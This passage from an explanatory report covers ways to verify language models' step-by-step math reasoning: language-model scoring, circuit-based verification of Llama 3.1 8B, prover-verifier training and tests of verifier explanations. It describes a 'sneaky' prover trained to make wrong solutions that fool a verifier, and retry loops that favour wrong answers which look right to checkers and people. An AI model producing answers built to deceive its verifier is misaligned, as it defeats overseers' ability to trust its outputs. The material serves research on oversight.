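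The range is probably too high. The threshold treats answers of different lengths unevenly, since one wrong step makes a four-step answer flawed (0.75) but not a five-step one (0.80). Advani's figures for GSM8K alone are 44% to 63%, whereas Zheng and colleagues' mathematicians found errors in only seven of 200 solutions that reached the correct answer to the same kind of problem. The two studies used different sets of models, but both included Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the much stricter scoring by language models probably accounts for most of the gap. On ProcessBench's hardest problems, however, the mathematicians found errors in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, so a verifier that rejects such a solution may be pointing to a real flaw, even though the rejection counts as a false reject.

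Advani also distilled the language models' scores into a classifier with about 300,000 parameters. It recognised flawed reasoning with an F1 of 0.86 and took 5 to 10 milliseconds per answer. Like LiLaVe and the preference-only verifiers, it gives no explanation.

Answering why the frozen model made an error requires looking inside it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using a method called circuit-based reasoning verification:

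1. They replaced parts of each layer with trained substitutes called transcoders. These do nearly the same calculation using a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "multiplication".
2. For each reasoning step, a program traced which input tokens and features had most influenced the output, and drew them as a graph.
3. The program summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they connected.
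4. A set of decision trees used these numbers to predict whether the step was right.

The method distinguished right steps from wrong ones better than any of nine simpler methods that used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. Its AUC was 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best of the others, and 0.70 on GSM8K, compared with 0.63. It was still a poor practical check on GSM8K, because catching 95% of the wrong steps would have meant flagging 80% of the right ones. It also transferred badly between subjects. After training on arithmetic, its AUC on GSM8K was 0.57, little better than guessing.

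Researchers can test a graph-based explanation by changing the model's computation. When Llama evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph showed an unusually active "multiplication" feature. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This is much stronger evidence of what caused the error than a written explanation, though it comes from a case study and from a version of the model with substituted parts.

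The method needs the model's weights and a set of trained transcoders, so it can't be used on a model available only through a paid interface. Zhao and colleagues also consider it too resource-intensive for routine checking. However, a developer does have the verifier's weights and could in principle use the same method to study why the verifier rejects particular answers.

### Training the large model to be easier to check

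Earlier work tried to make the large model's own solutions clearer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were right, and trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

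The training also made people with limited time more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to answer correctly.

The method changes the large model's weights, so it can't be used on a frozen model. A developer can at most prompt the model for short, numbered steps. The sneaky prover is still relevant, because a system that retries until the verifier accepts an answer also selects for wrong answers that look right to the verifier, and some of these may look right to people too.

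### Two tests of an explanation

A developer can test whether a verdict depends on the step that the explanation criticises by changing that step and running the verifier again. The developer also has to vary the final answer separately, because the verdict may depend on that instead. Suppose the question asks for the full price of three of the shirts, and the frozen model puts one shirt at $48 and the total at $144. If the verifier's explanation marks the $48 as wrong, the developer would change the $48 and the $144 in separate runs.

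| Price of one shirt | Total | Expected result if the verdict depends on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| $48 (wrong) | $144 (wrong) | Reject, with an objection to the first step |
| $50 (right) | $150 (right) | Accept |
| $48 (wrong) | $150 (right) | Reject, with an objection to the first step |
| $50 (right) | $144 (wrong) | Reject, with an objection to the second step |

If the verifier accepts the third version, its verdict on the total is correct, but the criticised step did not decide it. The developer should repeat this on a few hundred rejected answers and, as a control, reword a step without changing its meaning. If repairing the criticised step reverses 70% of the rejections and harmless rewording reverses 40%, many of the verdicts are unstable. The developer can also add Tapwal and colleagues' labels to the test, for example by stating that a famous or an obscure model wrote the answer.

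The other test measures whether explanations help people find errors. One group of reviewers sees only the question and answer, a second also sees the verdict, and a third also sees the verdict and explanation. The second group is necessary because the word "rejected" alone may make reviewers look harder. The answers should include some that the verifier misjudged, since a persuasive explanation could lead reviewers to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

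*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests this risk is real. In its experiment, people read a model's reasoning about moral questions, some of it with planted errors. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they detected an error. They also missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented facts. An explanation that points out an omission may therefore help more than one that points out a contradiction or an invented fact, and the test should include both kinds of error.

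The groups need to be fairly large. If reviewers find 60% of 100 errors with the verdict alone and 70% of another 100 with the explanation, the 95% interval on the ten-point difference is about ±13 points. With 400 errors in each group, it is about ±7. The developer should also record false alarms and reviewing time. In the earlier cost example, 180 reviews cost 20 units each. If reading the explanations made each review a tenth longer, the reviews would cost another 360 units, which is 18 times the cost of all 1,000 checks.
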